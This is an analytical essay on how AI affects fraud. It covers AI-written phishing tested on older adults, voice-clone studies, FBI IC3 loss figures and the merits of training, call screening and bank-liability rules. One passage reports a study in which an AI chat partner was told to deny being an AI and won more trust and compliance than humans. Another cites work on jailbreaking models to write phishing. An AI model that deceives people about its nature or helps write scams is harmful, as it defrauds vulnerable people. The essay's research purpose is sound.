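#### Writing the first message

AI can write fluently in languages the scammer doesn't speak, without the spelling mistakes that people have learned to look for. It can also word each message differently, which makes bulk messages harder for spam filters to recognize.

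*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that about 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for an AI-written phishing email. The volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state, and had agreed to take part in a behavioral study on emails. The researchers sent each of them one to three emails. Anyone who clicked a link immediately saw a page explaining the study and asking follow-up questions.

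That is about 12 people, so the margin of error is around 6 points. The study shows that AI can write phishing emails that work on some older people, but it does not show that they work better than emails written by scammers, because AI wrote all of the emails tested. The volunteers may also not have been typical. Members of a computer club probably know more about phishing than most people their age, while people who sign up for a study on emails may be more willing to open an unfamiliar one.

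#### Imitating a voice or a face

A scammer can use a cloned voice to pose as the teacher's grandson. Researchers have run experiments on two different questions about this, and the results depend heavily on the question.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues (2025) judged a voice clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. The study cloned the voices of more than 200 speakers, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). The 80% figure is more relevant to family emergency scams, because a frightened grandmother is listening for whether the caller is her grandson, not whether the voice is synthetic.

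A larger study found that clones are less convincing. *VIPBench* (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the voices belonged to the same person. The voices were those of 100 public figures. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged the voices to be the same person's in 59% of responses, well below 80%.

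The two studies used different speakers and probably different cloning systems, which could account for much of the gap. People also sometimes mistake two real recordings of one person for two people, so flaws in the clones may not explain all of the 41%. But listeners disagreed with the true speaker labels most often for clones, so cloning does seem to lose some of the likeness. A clone that fools only half of its listeners is still useful to a scammer who can call hundreds of families.

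*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used audio closer to a real scam. Participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some in AI voices and some recorded by people. On average, they told the two apart less accurately than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they relied on misleading cues. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current AI voices can reproduce, and often judged real people to be artificial. The same mistake could lead people to distrust genuine calls from a bank or a relative.

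*The Voiceprint Fallacy* reports a better result from Groh and colleagues (2024), whose participants correctly identified AI-generated speech about 72% of the time in a study of political speeches. Müller and colleagues (2022) found no advantage for people with experience in information technology, and found that older listeners were easier to fool than younger ones.

A real scam call differs from these experiments in ways that could help or hurt the scammer. The teacher hasn't been told that some voices are fake, the phone line hides small flaws in a fake voice, and she may be too alarmed to listen carefully. But she knows her grandson's voice much better than a participant knows a stranger's, and she can ask the caller a question or hang up and call her grandson.

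Video works differently because the scammer can prepare it in advance and show the same clip to thousands of people. AARP, which represents older Americans, describes what happened to David Amron, a surgeon who specializes in lipedema, a painful buildup of fat under the skin. He found a Facebook video in which he appeared to be selling a $50 "miracle" cream for it, though he had never made the video or endorsed the product. The FBI says fake investment clubs use the same technique with celebrities and chief executives. In the example, the teacher might see such a video before she ever speaks to the scammer.

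#### Keeping up the conversation

Persuading someone to invest their savings can take weeks of daily messages. This has been the most labor-intensive part of the scam. The FBI reports that the criminal groups in Southeast Asia behind many of these schemes use human trafficking victims as forced labor.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied whether AI could do this work. The researchers interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and concluded that 87% of the labor is structured conversation that AI could readily take over. They also found that scam organizations already use AI widely.

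In the experiment, each participant chatted for seven days with two partners, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was an AI. Both partners followed an agenda based on scam playbooks and victims' chat records, offering emotional support and regular contact. The researchers instructed the AI to deny being an AI. At the end, participants rated how much they trusted each partner, and the researchers then told them that one was an AI.

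Participants trusted the AI significantly more, in the statistical sense, than they trusted the human partners. They also did what the AI asked 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the humans. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 22 participants, and the gap is about 10 people against 4.

The human partners came from one of the researchers' universities and weren't professional scammers. A student with classes to attend may have replied more slowly and less attentively than an AI that can reply at any hour. Experienced criminals might have done better. An AI would still be useful to scammers if it came reasonably close to the best of them at a small fraction of the cost.

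#### Running many scams at once

The FBI notes that AI lets scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient. Before AI, they could send a million identical emails, but they couldn't hold that many conversations.

Suppose a worker who costs $2 an hour spends 30 hours chatting with each target, and one target in 500 eventually pays $20,000. Each target brings in $40 on average but costs $60 in labor, so the scammer loses an average of $20 per target. The scammer would do better to drop most targets early and concentrate on the few who seem promising. If AI cuts the cost of each conversation to $1, the average profit is $39 per target, and all of them are worth pursuing.

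AI could therefore increase total losses without making any single scam more convincing. The share of attempts that succeed might fall, because scammers would also target people who are less likely to pay.

There is little reliable data on how much scammers use AI. Bob Sullivan, who hosts a podcast on scams for AARP, says people until recently might have encountered one or two AI-generated scams a year, whereas call centers now send tens of thousands of scam messages a minute. His comparison is between what one person receives and what call centers send, and call centers could have sent most of those messages without AI.

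#### Getting the money

AI seems to help scammers least with collecting the payment. The teacher's $50,000 still has to pass through a bank, a card network or a cryptocurrency exchange, and whether she can recover it depends on which one. About 74% of the losses that the FBI labels AI-related involved cryptocurrency, which scammers had already favored for years.

### From clicks and trust to losses

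The phishing experiment can't be used to estimate how many people AI will defraud. If each volunteer received two emails on average, an 11% success rate per person implies a rate per email, $p$, of about 6%:

$$1 - (1-p)^2 = 0.11 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.057$$

At that rate, someone who received one such email every day would click on about 20 a year. More than half of adults encounter scam messages daily, yet Gallup found that only 6% lost money to a scam in 2025.

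A phishing email can fail to cause a loss for several reasons. Spam filters stop many real phishing emails before anyone sees them. A person who clicks still has to enter a password or card number, and many will notice something odd about the website. The bank may also block the payment. The researchers' emails may have been much more convincing than the typical scam message, in which case the click rate would apply more to careful scammers than to most scammers.

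Trust has similar limits as a measure. People who like their chat partner after a week may do a small favor but refuse to send $500. Ethics rules prevent researchers from taking participants' savings, so no experiment of this kind can test the final step directly. Unlike the researchers, real scammers can also spend months on one person and try again after a first failure.

Experiments like these are better for comparing methods than for predicting losses. If people were randomly assigned to receive either AI-written or human-written emails, a large difference in clicks would be good evidence that one kind works better, even if few clicks led to a payment. The conversation study made a comparison like this, but the phishing study of older adults did not.

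### How much fraud the FBI connects to AI

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI labels 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893,346,472. That makes AI-related complaints 2.2% of the total:

$$\frac{22{,}364}{1{,}008{,}597} \approx 2.2\%$$

and their share of losses about twice as high:

$$\frac{893}{20{,}877} \approx 4.3\%$$

More than 95% of reported losses were therefore in complaints that didn't mention AI. The share varied widely by type of crime:

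| Crime type | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
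| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% | 2.2% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Without investment fraud, AI's share of losses would be 2.1%. Scams that clone the voice of a grandchild in trouble get far more attention, but the FBI puts losses from such "distress" scams at just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total.

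The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. About two-thirds of this gap is due to investment fraud, which has by far the largest losses of the common crime types and makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The gap therefore doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

The page for *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) describes older adults as "hit hardest". People aged 60 and over reported 39% of AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses. Their complaints mentioned AI less often than complaints overall (1.6% compared with 2.2%). The AI-related figures mostly reflect how much money older people lose to scams in general.

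#### No trend yet

IC3's 2025 report is its first with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. In the report's three-year tables for older complainants, the FBI lists the AI category as not captured in 2023 or 2024, which leaves only one year of data, too little to show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

It does allow a rough check on the claim that AI is driving the increase. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.877 billion in 2025. Even if there had been no AI-related losses at all in 2024, the $893 million would account for only about a fifth of the rise:

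$$\frac{0.893}{20.877 - 16.6} \approx 21\%$$

AI could have caused more of the increase only if many victims didn't mention it.

#### From millions to billions

*AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) reported the $893 million as losses "from AI-related crimes", which is close to the FBI's wording but suggests more certainty than the data support. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen's headline put the cost of AI-powered scams in the billions.

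beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarizes a report from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, which puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion and that of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The AI estimate appears to be scaled up from the FBI's figure of $893 million. The group's total is 7.1 times the IC3 total, and $893 million multiplied by 7.1 is $6.3 billion. AI's share is 4.3% in both cases, so the estimate adds no new evidence about how often scammers use AI. Scaling this way assumes that victims report the same share of losses whether or not a scam uses AI.

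### Why the FBI's figure could be too low or too high

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if investigators haven't established that the scammer used AI.

Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. A fluent email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the best voice clones are hard to distinguish from real speech. In a 2025 University of Michigan poll cited by AARP, only 6% of people aged 50 and over were very confident that they could spot false information made with AI. The differences between types of crime fit this explanation. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, is an obvious use for AI-written email, yet only 0.5% of complaints about it mention AI. The share is about eleven times as high for investment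 fraud, where a victim may later learn that a celebrity's endorsement was a deepfake.

About 986,000 complaints don't mention AI. If scammers used AI unnoticed in just 3% of them, that would be nearly 30,000 complaints, more than all those that do mention it.

Many victims of investment fraud probably don't realize how far AI may be involved, as the FBI argues, but the evidence it cites doesn't demonstrate this. The FBI points to the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion in all investment losses. The gap would be the same size if scammers had used AI in only 7% of these frauds by value and every victim had noticed.

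The figure may also be too high. Victims may blame AI because they have seen news stories about it, or because being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a person. Scammers also use AI as a selling point. A fake trading site that promises high returns from an "AI trading bot" may use no AI, but a complaint that mentions the bot would still count as AI-related. This could explain some of the high share for investment fraud.

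The FBI's tables contain another sign that the AI label is applied loosely. The crime types listed for AI-related complaints add up to 13,496, which leaves about 8,900 complaints, or 40%, without a listed type, compared with 24% of all complaints. Perhaps people who mention AI are more likely to report vague suspicions that analysts can't classify. The AI-related complaints without a listed type account for only about 11% of the AI-related losses.

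Both kinds of error can be put into one formula. Let $a$ be the share of AI-related losses in which the scammer really used AI, and $s$ the share of all AI-assisted losses in which the victim mentioned it. Then

$$\text{AI-assisted losses} = \$893 \text{ million} \times \frac{a}{s}$$

The values below are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either share:

| Mentions of AI that are correct ($a$) | AI-assisted losses where the victim mentions AI ($s$) | AI-assisted losses | Share of all reported losses |
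|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $0.4 billion | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | $0.9 billion | 4% |
| 50% | 20% | $2.2 billion | 11% |
| 80% | 10% | $7.1 billion | 34% |

The FBI's data is compatible with every row. The lower rows seem more likely than the first two, because AI is cheap, widely available and hard for victims to notice, and people inside scam operations say they use it. But both 4% and a third are guesses at AI's share of fraud.

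### Using AI and causing a loss

Even a perfect count of scams that used AI wouldn't show how much fraud AI causes. If the retired teacher's scammer used AI to translate his messages, her $50,000 is an AI-assisted loss. But the same gang might have taken her money two years earlier with a human translator, in which case AI only reduced its costs. Suppose AI-assisted losses were $2.2 billion and 70% of them would have happened anyway. AI would then have caused about $660 million, or 3% of total losses.

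AI may instead help a gang find the teacher and then play no part in the conversation, so her messages would contain no sign of it.

An audit of complaints could provide better data on how often scammers use AI. The FBI could randomly sample about 500 complaints that mention AI and 500 that don't, and ask specialists to examine any messages, recordings and videos the victims had saved. If they found AI in 10% of the second group, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to improve on the current guesses. The audit would work better for audio and video than for text, because there is no reliable way to tell whether AI wrote a short message. Chat logs and account records that police seize from scam operations would help to show how often scammers use AI to write text.

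Measuring AI's effect on scams requires comparing scams that use it with similar scams that don't. The best evidence from a single scam operation would be its own records from before and after it adopted AI, showing how many people it contacted, how many paid and how much. Records from several operations that adopted AI at different times would be better, because they would help separate AI's effect from a general rise in fraud, which would affect all the operations at once.

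Comparing countries by language could also test whether AI increases fraud losses. Few scammers speak Finnish or Icelandic, so fluent AI translation should help them far more in Finland and Iceland than in English-speaking countries. If losses in those countries grew much faster after good AI translation became available, and their banks and reporting rules hadn't changed, AI would be the likely cause.

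Consumer Reports could ask the same questions every year about the past 12 months, including whether a scam involved a voice or video that turned out to be fake. That would still miss the fakes that nobody noticed, but a large change from one year to the next would be informative. The existing data is also getting old for a technology that changes this quickly. The FBI's figures stop at the end of 2025, and interviews for the main survey ended on 10 April 2026, before security agencies reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

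## Who should stop scams, and which protections work

When Consumer Reports asked who has the primary responsibility for stopping digital scams, 29% of Americans chose the companies that own social media, messaging and sales platforms. The federal government came next at 18%, then individual consumers at 16% and financial companies at 14%. The remaining 23% gave some other answer or none.

Platforms' lead is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the other three is less certain, because the margin of error for the difference between two answers of this size is a little over two points. The government probably ranks ahead of financial companies, but consumers could rank above or below either.

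The ranking also depends on the question. AP-NORC had people rate each party separately, and banks went from last place to first:

| Party | Consumer Reports: has the primary responsibility | AP-NORC: has a great deal or quite a lot of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms (AP-NORC: social media companies) | 29% | 58% |
| Federal government | 18% | 54% |
| Individuals | 16% | 57% |
| Financial companies (AP-NORC: banks and card companies) | 14% | 65% |

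These results are compatible. Someone who thinks platforms should do the most and banks nearly as much would be counted under both in the AP-NORC poll, but only under platforms in the Consumer Reports survey.

Aspen Digital's *Take9* (2026) reports a third poll, which asked about staying safe online, while Consumer Reports asked about stopping scams. In the poll, 83% of people said keeping people safe online was generally up to "me", and 17% said it was up to the government or law enforcement. When the alternative was tech companies, 76% chose "me" and 24% chose the companies. This is weak evidence that the public wants to excuse companies from stopping scams, because most people would also say it's up to them to lock their front door, and they still expect the police to deal with burglars.

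### What the common habits block

In the Consumer Reports survey, 69% of adults said they inspect links in texts and emails before clicking, 60% use multi-factor authentication and 48% have turned on automatic software updates.

| Habit | What it can block | What it can't block |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting links | Fake login pages at look-alike addresses | Phone calls, fake shops, messages without links |
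| Multi-factor authentication | Logins with a stolen or reused password | Codes the victim gives away, payments the victim makes |
| Automatic updates | Malware that uses flaws the maker has fixed | New flaws, and any scam that relies on persuasion |

Inspecting a link helps only people who know how to read one. The end of a domain name shows who controls the site, so yourbank.com.account-check.net belongs to the owner of account-check.net, but many people would stop reading at "yourbank.com". Phones often cut off long addresses, and some genuine companies use link shorteners that hide the destination. It's safer to ignore the link and open the company's app or type its address. Inspecting a link also doesn't expose a fake shop that uses its own address.

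Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code sent to a phone. It works well against a criminal who found the password in a leaked file, but less well against a fake login page that collects the code too and passes it to the real site within seconds. Passkeys and physical security keys protect against such pages because the device checks the site's address and won't log in to a fake one. None of these methods helps when the victim logs in normally and sends money to a scammer.

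Aspen Digital (2024) reported that 80% of adults used multi-factor authentication for at least one online account, but the 60% figure doesn't necessarily mean that use has declined. Someone who uses it only for their bank might answer yes to a question about "at least one account" and no to a more general one. As with the jump from 46% to 91%, the figures can be safely compared only if the question wording stayed the same.

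Updates are the least relevant of these habits to the losses in the survey, most of which probably came from deception rather than software flaws. They are still worth having because they are nearly free and run automatically.

### Why calling back beats a cloned voice

A scammer can clone a grandson's voice and easily fake his name and number on caller ID. But however convincing the clone is, his grandmother will reach his phone if she hangs up and dials the number she has used for years.

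The scammer would have to take over the grandson's number to intercept her call, perhaps by persuading his phone company to move it to a new SIM card, or infect her phone with software that diverts calls. Criminals do both, but each takes much more work than cloning a voice and has to succeed against that particular family. Listening for flaws in the voice, by contrast, becomes less useful as voice cloning improves.

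Calling back to check a suspicious text works only if the number comes from a source the scammer doesn't control, such as the back of a bank card or an existing contact. A number in the text itself is useless, and one in a search result may belong to an advertiser posing as the bank. Calling back doesn't help against a fake investment adviser or online lover, because the only number the victim has is the scammer's.

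### How much training helps

Most large experiments on scam training take place in workplaces, where an employer can send thousands of fake phishing emails and record who clicks. Anyone who clicks usually lands on a page that explains the mistake.

The best evidence comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, in which Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed a trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. In 2023 the organization randomly divided them into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month for eight months. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either generic or tailored to that email. Those in the control group saw only an error message.

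Training lowered the share of recipients who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The control group's click rate averaged about 13.8% across the ten emails, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. The choice of email had a much larger effect. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December would see a large drop in clicks, and could easily mistake it for an effect of training.

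The training reached few people because only those who clicked saw it, and a typical email fooled about 10% of recipients. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish training may already be more careful. The mandatory annual security course made no visible difference, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier.

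A reduction of one in eight is worth even less against a scammer who keeps trying. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of clicking on each email, and training cuts that to 8.8%. The chance of clicking on at least one of eight emails falls only from

$$1 - 0.90^8 \approx 57\%$$

to

$$1 - 0.912^8 \approx 52\%$$

In the trial itself, 56% of employees clicked at least once over the eight months.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit from training among 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. About half watched videos and took a quiz, and the other half also did interactive exercises. Each then received one fake phishing email. The company's compliance rules left only 462 people in the untrained control group, too few to support the paper's title. If about 10% of that group clicked, the margin of error for the comparison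 with trained employees is about 2.8 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit the size of the one at UC San Diego Health. The comparison between the two trained groups is much more informative because each had about 6,000 people, and it showed no added benefit from the exercises.

Rozema and Davis also found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group they examined, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. A security team that acts on the first report can delete the message from everyone else's inbox. A person at home gets this kind of protection only if their email provider, phone company or bank acts on other people's reports.

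Training can also backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 rounds of fake phishing emails at a university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one round had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Part of that gap exists because some people click more in general. The researchers estimate the rest at 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, which would mean that clicking and then seeing the training page made people more likely to click again.

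They suggest that a fake attack with no consequences may embolden people. The repeat clicking largely disappeared when the page used an emotional appeal or urged people to report suspicious emails. But the analysis used old records and had no group that clicked without getting a training page, so it can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking. The range is also wide, from 1.4 points, which would make the problem minor, to 7.1, which would account for about two-thirds of the gap.

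#### A campaign that reduced payments to scammers

The most encouraging trial, reported in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025), tested mailings to people who had just tried to pay for a fake prize or lottery. When US postal inspectors identify an address that scammers use to collect money, they hold the envelopes sent there and eventually return them to the victims. Researchers used the return addresses to find these victims, then randomly assigned some households to get an educational letter and others to get a series of varied mailings urging them to "Be a Fraud Fighter". The control group got its envelope back with the usual yellow sticker and no explanation.

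Over the next four months, the series of mailings cut the share of households that sent money to another mail scam by five percentage points, according to Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*. The earlier summary gives the same effect as a 22% reduction in risk. Together the two figures imply that about 23% of the control group paid again, compared with about 18% of those who got the mailings:

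$$\frac{5}{0.22} \approx 23$$

The campaign stopped one in every 20 households it wrote to from paying again. The trial had 2,253 participants, fewer than the workplace studies, and the statistical evidence isn't overwhelming (p = 0.029). But it measured whether people sent money, which matters much more than whether they clicked.

The mailings probably worked better than workplace training partly because they went only to people at very high risk. About 6% of adults lose money to a scam in a year, by Gallup's estimate, while nearly a quarter of the households that got the mailings would otherwise have paid again within four months. The mailings were also repeated, and they came by mail, as the scams did. The same approach may not work against text scams, or for people who have never been scammed. Still, banks and payment apps could try something similar, because they often learn that an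 account belongs to a scammer and can see which other customers have paid it.

### Take9 and its critics

In the 2026 report, Craig Newmark calls for "straightforward tools" such as Take9, alongside better policies and support from industry. Take9 is a public campaign that asks people to pause for nine seconds before they click, download or share. Newmark's foundation launched it in September 2024 at an Aspen cybersecurity conference (Dhalla and O'Connell's *Take 9 Seconds for a Safer World* (2024)). Aspen Digital, which co-publishes the survey, also promotes the campaign, so the endorsement in the report isn't independent. The campaign's latest advertisements star Count von Count from Sesame Street (MediaPost's *'Sesame Street''s The Count Takes On Online Fraud, Scams* (2026)).

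In *Why Take9 Won't Improve Cybersecurity* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath, who studies why people fall for phishing, argue that nobody will pause for nine seconds before every link. Someone who clicks on 200 links a day would spend half an hour waiting. Schneier and Vishwanath also say that the Department of Homeland Security promoted much the same message in 2016, under the slogan "Stop. Think. Connect.", without success.

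Their more important objection is that a pause helps only people who know what to look for. Someone who can't tell a real bank email from a fake one after two seconds won't be able to after nine. They would rather have software that makes people suspicious at the right moment and shows them why, such as with a note that the sender has never written to them before. They also object to the implication that victims are at fault for not pausing, when companies have built systems that ordinary people can't use safely.

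Aspen Digital published its case for the campaign in April 2026. It doesn't mention the critics but discusses some of the same issues. In its polling, only 32% of people strongly agreed that they were confident they could spot a dangerous message, and 22% strongly agreed that they knew which tools to use. A quarter took no action to stay safe online. Aspen Digital argues that such people need a simple and encouraging first step, and that slowing down is "tested and trusted" advice, but it doesn't cite a trial in which slowing down reduced losses.

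Take9's *9 Seconds for a Safer World* now also tells people what to do with the nine seconds, such as checking the sender's address, going directly to the company's website or app, and hanging up and calling their bank on its published number. This answers much of the objection about knowledge, though the website also recommends looking for typos, which are no longer a reliable sign of a scam.

The critics seem right about links, since clicking is routine and the workplace trials suggest that general advice changes it only a little. But a pause makes more sense before an unusual payment. Schneier and Vishwanath are right that clicking on a link isn't stressful, but a call from a crying grandson who needs bail money is. Most people make unusual payments no more than a few times a year, so waiting is little trouble, and it gives them time to call someone. The Fraud Fighter trial also weakens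 the broader claim that awareness campaigns don't work, though it sent several mailings to recent victims, which is very different from a Sesame Street advertisement for everyone.

### AI tools that screen calls and messages

Phone companies and phone makers now use AI to help detect scams. Some Google Pixel phones can analyze a call and warn the user if the conversation follows a pattern typical of scams, such as a supposed bank official asking for gift cards. The model runs on the phone, so the audio doesn't have to go to Google. Apple's iPhones can ask an unknown caller for a name and a reason for calling, and show the answer before the owner picks up. This deters automated calls, but a scammer can lie about who they are and why they're calling.

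There is little independent evidence on whether these tools reduce losses. A high detection rate in a company's own tests is not very informative unless the company also reports its false alarm rate, and the acceptable false alarm rate depends on how common scams are.

Suppose a tool catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If 30 of every 100 calls from unknown numbers are scams, it will catch 27 and raise a false alarm on fewer than one of the genuine calls. A bank using an equally accurate tool on payments would do much worse. At the fraud rate Zelle gives, 200 in every million payments are fraudulent. The tool would catch 180 of them and flag about 10,000 genuine payments:

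$$\frac{0.01 \times 999{,}800}{0.90 \times 200} \approx 56$$

That is 56 false alarms for each scam it catches. A bank can lower that ratio by concentrating on large payments to new recipients, where fraud is more common, but it can't avoid the trade-off between catching scams and flagging legitimate payments.

Schneier and Vishwanath warn that false alarms also lead people to ignore real ones, and that scammers could use the same tools to find wording that gets through. One reader commented below their essay that nearly all email at his workplace came from outside, so he no longer noticed the "external sender" warning. Warning people during voice and video calls is even harder, because the warning has to interrupt a conversation with someone the user may already trust.

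Screening is more promising than asking everyone to become an expert at spotting scams, because it runs all the time and a company can improve it for millions of people at once. The best test would be to switch it on for a random half of willing customers and compare how much money each half loses to scams.

### Making companies responsible

Companies have more reason to build such protections if they pay when scams succeed. Britain, Australia and the United States are taking different approaches.

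| Approach | Who bears the cost | When a victim gets money back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement rules | The sending and receiving banks, half each | By default, with limited exceptions | Platforms where scams begin pay nothing |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Any covered company that fails its duties | If a company broke the rules | Victims may struggle to show who failed |
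| US proposals to verify advertisers | Platforms, through the cost of checks | Not directly | Covers only scams that use advertisements |

#### Britain

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment companies have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer. The victim's bank normally refunds up to £85,000 within five business days and recovers half from the company that received the money. It can deduct up to £100 from each claim, and it can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. The negligence exception and the deduction don't apply to people whose circumstances, such as dementia or a recent bereavement, left them unable to protect themselves.

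Splitting the cost is the most important part of the design because it gives the bank that opened the scammer's account a reason to look for signs of fraud.

According to early figures from the payments regulator, victims got back nearly nine-tenths of the money lost in cases covered by the rules. In 2023, when most large banks followed a voluntary code, victims of this type of fraud got back about two-thirds. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 2023 figure includes cases the rules would exclude.

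The rules have big gaps. They exclude cards, cash, cryptocurrency and payments sent abroad. Someone who moves savings to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends coins to a fake investment site generally gets nothing, since the bank transfer went to an account they controlled. Victims with small losses can also get little back. A £100 deduction would take more than half of the refund on a loss of $235 (around £175), the median in the American survey.

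British banks raised much the same objection to guaranteed refunds as Zelle has in New York, that they would invite many more scams or false claims. The number of cases in Britain fell in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, although the total amount lost rose. Banks were also tightening their checks, so the fall doesn't prove that refunds leave behavior unchanged, but it counts against the more alarming predictions.

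Cost is a more serious objection. A single £85,000 refund can hurt a small payment company, and payment companies of any size can pass the expense on to customers who have never been scammed. The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rules took effect, after the industry objected. Banks that are liable will also block more genuine payments. Britain now lets them hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, which frustrates someone buying a car but gives a victim time to talk to a relative. The hold serves the same purpose as Take9's pause, but the customer doesn't have to remember to do it.

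#### Australia

Australia's law, passed in February 2025, covers more of the services that scams pass through. It will apply first to banks, phone companies and digital platforms, which will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams and to share information about them. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but they have no general right to a refund.

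The case for this approach is that one scam can involve several companies. It might begin with an advertisement on Facebook, continue by text and end with a bank transfer. Making all three companies responsible gives each a reason to act, and a bank that did everything right doesn't have to pay for a platform's negligence. The objection is that victims bear the loss unless somebody can show what went wrong. A retired teacher who has lost $50,000 can't see how many complaints the platform received about the advertisement, or how the bank's fraud system scored her payment. In Britain she wouldn't need to know, if the rules covered her payment.

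The duties depend on the government designating each industry and writing detailed codes, so the framework has no record to compare with Britain's. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before any of the duties applied, so the law did not cause that fall. The decline suggests that losses can drop without mandatory refunds, perhaps through closer cooperation between companies and the government's anti-scam center.

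#### The United States

American proposals target both banks and platforms. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, introduced in Congress in 2024, would have extended the existing law on electronic payments to transfers that customers were tricked into making, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. It didn't pass. The arguments for and against it are similar to those in Britain.

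The more active campaign concerns advertising. Supporters of the SAFE Platforms Act, a model bill for states, want platforms to verify advertisers' identities before running any of their ads, as banks must do for new customers. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) reports the campaigners' claim that Meta makes up to $16 billion a year in profit from scam ads. The figure comes from Reuters, which reported an internal Meta projection of revenue, not profit, from ads for scams and banned goods. Even a fraction of that amount would give Meta a strong financial reason to be slow to remove scam ads.

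Consumer Reports supports a bipartisan bill against online scams and has asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to act against Meta. It says that, by the estimates of Meta's own staff, the company took no action on 96% of the valid reports of fraud it received. Consumer Reports co-published the survey, so its campaigning is relevant when interpreting the question of who should stop scams, which 29% of respondents answered with "platforms".

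Verifying advertisers would make it harder for scammers to open a new account each time a platform closes the last one. It wouldn't stop criminals who use a stolen identity, set up a shell company or hijack a verified account. It would also add cost and delay for a plumber who wants to spend $50 on local ads, and would do nothing about scam texts, phone calls or messages from strangers. Federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so states that go further can expect legal challenges.

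Companies that sell AI tools could also be required to help prevent scams. Consumer Reports examined six free or cheap voice-cloning products and found that most had no meaningful safeguards against fraud or misuse. Requiring proof that the speaker has agreed to the cloning would only modestly burden honest customers, who mostly clone their own voices or those of people they work with. Determined criminals could switch to freely available models that nobody controls, so the rule would mainly stop less skilled ones.
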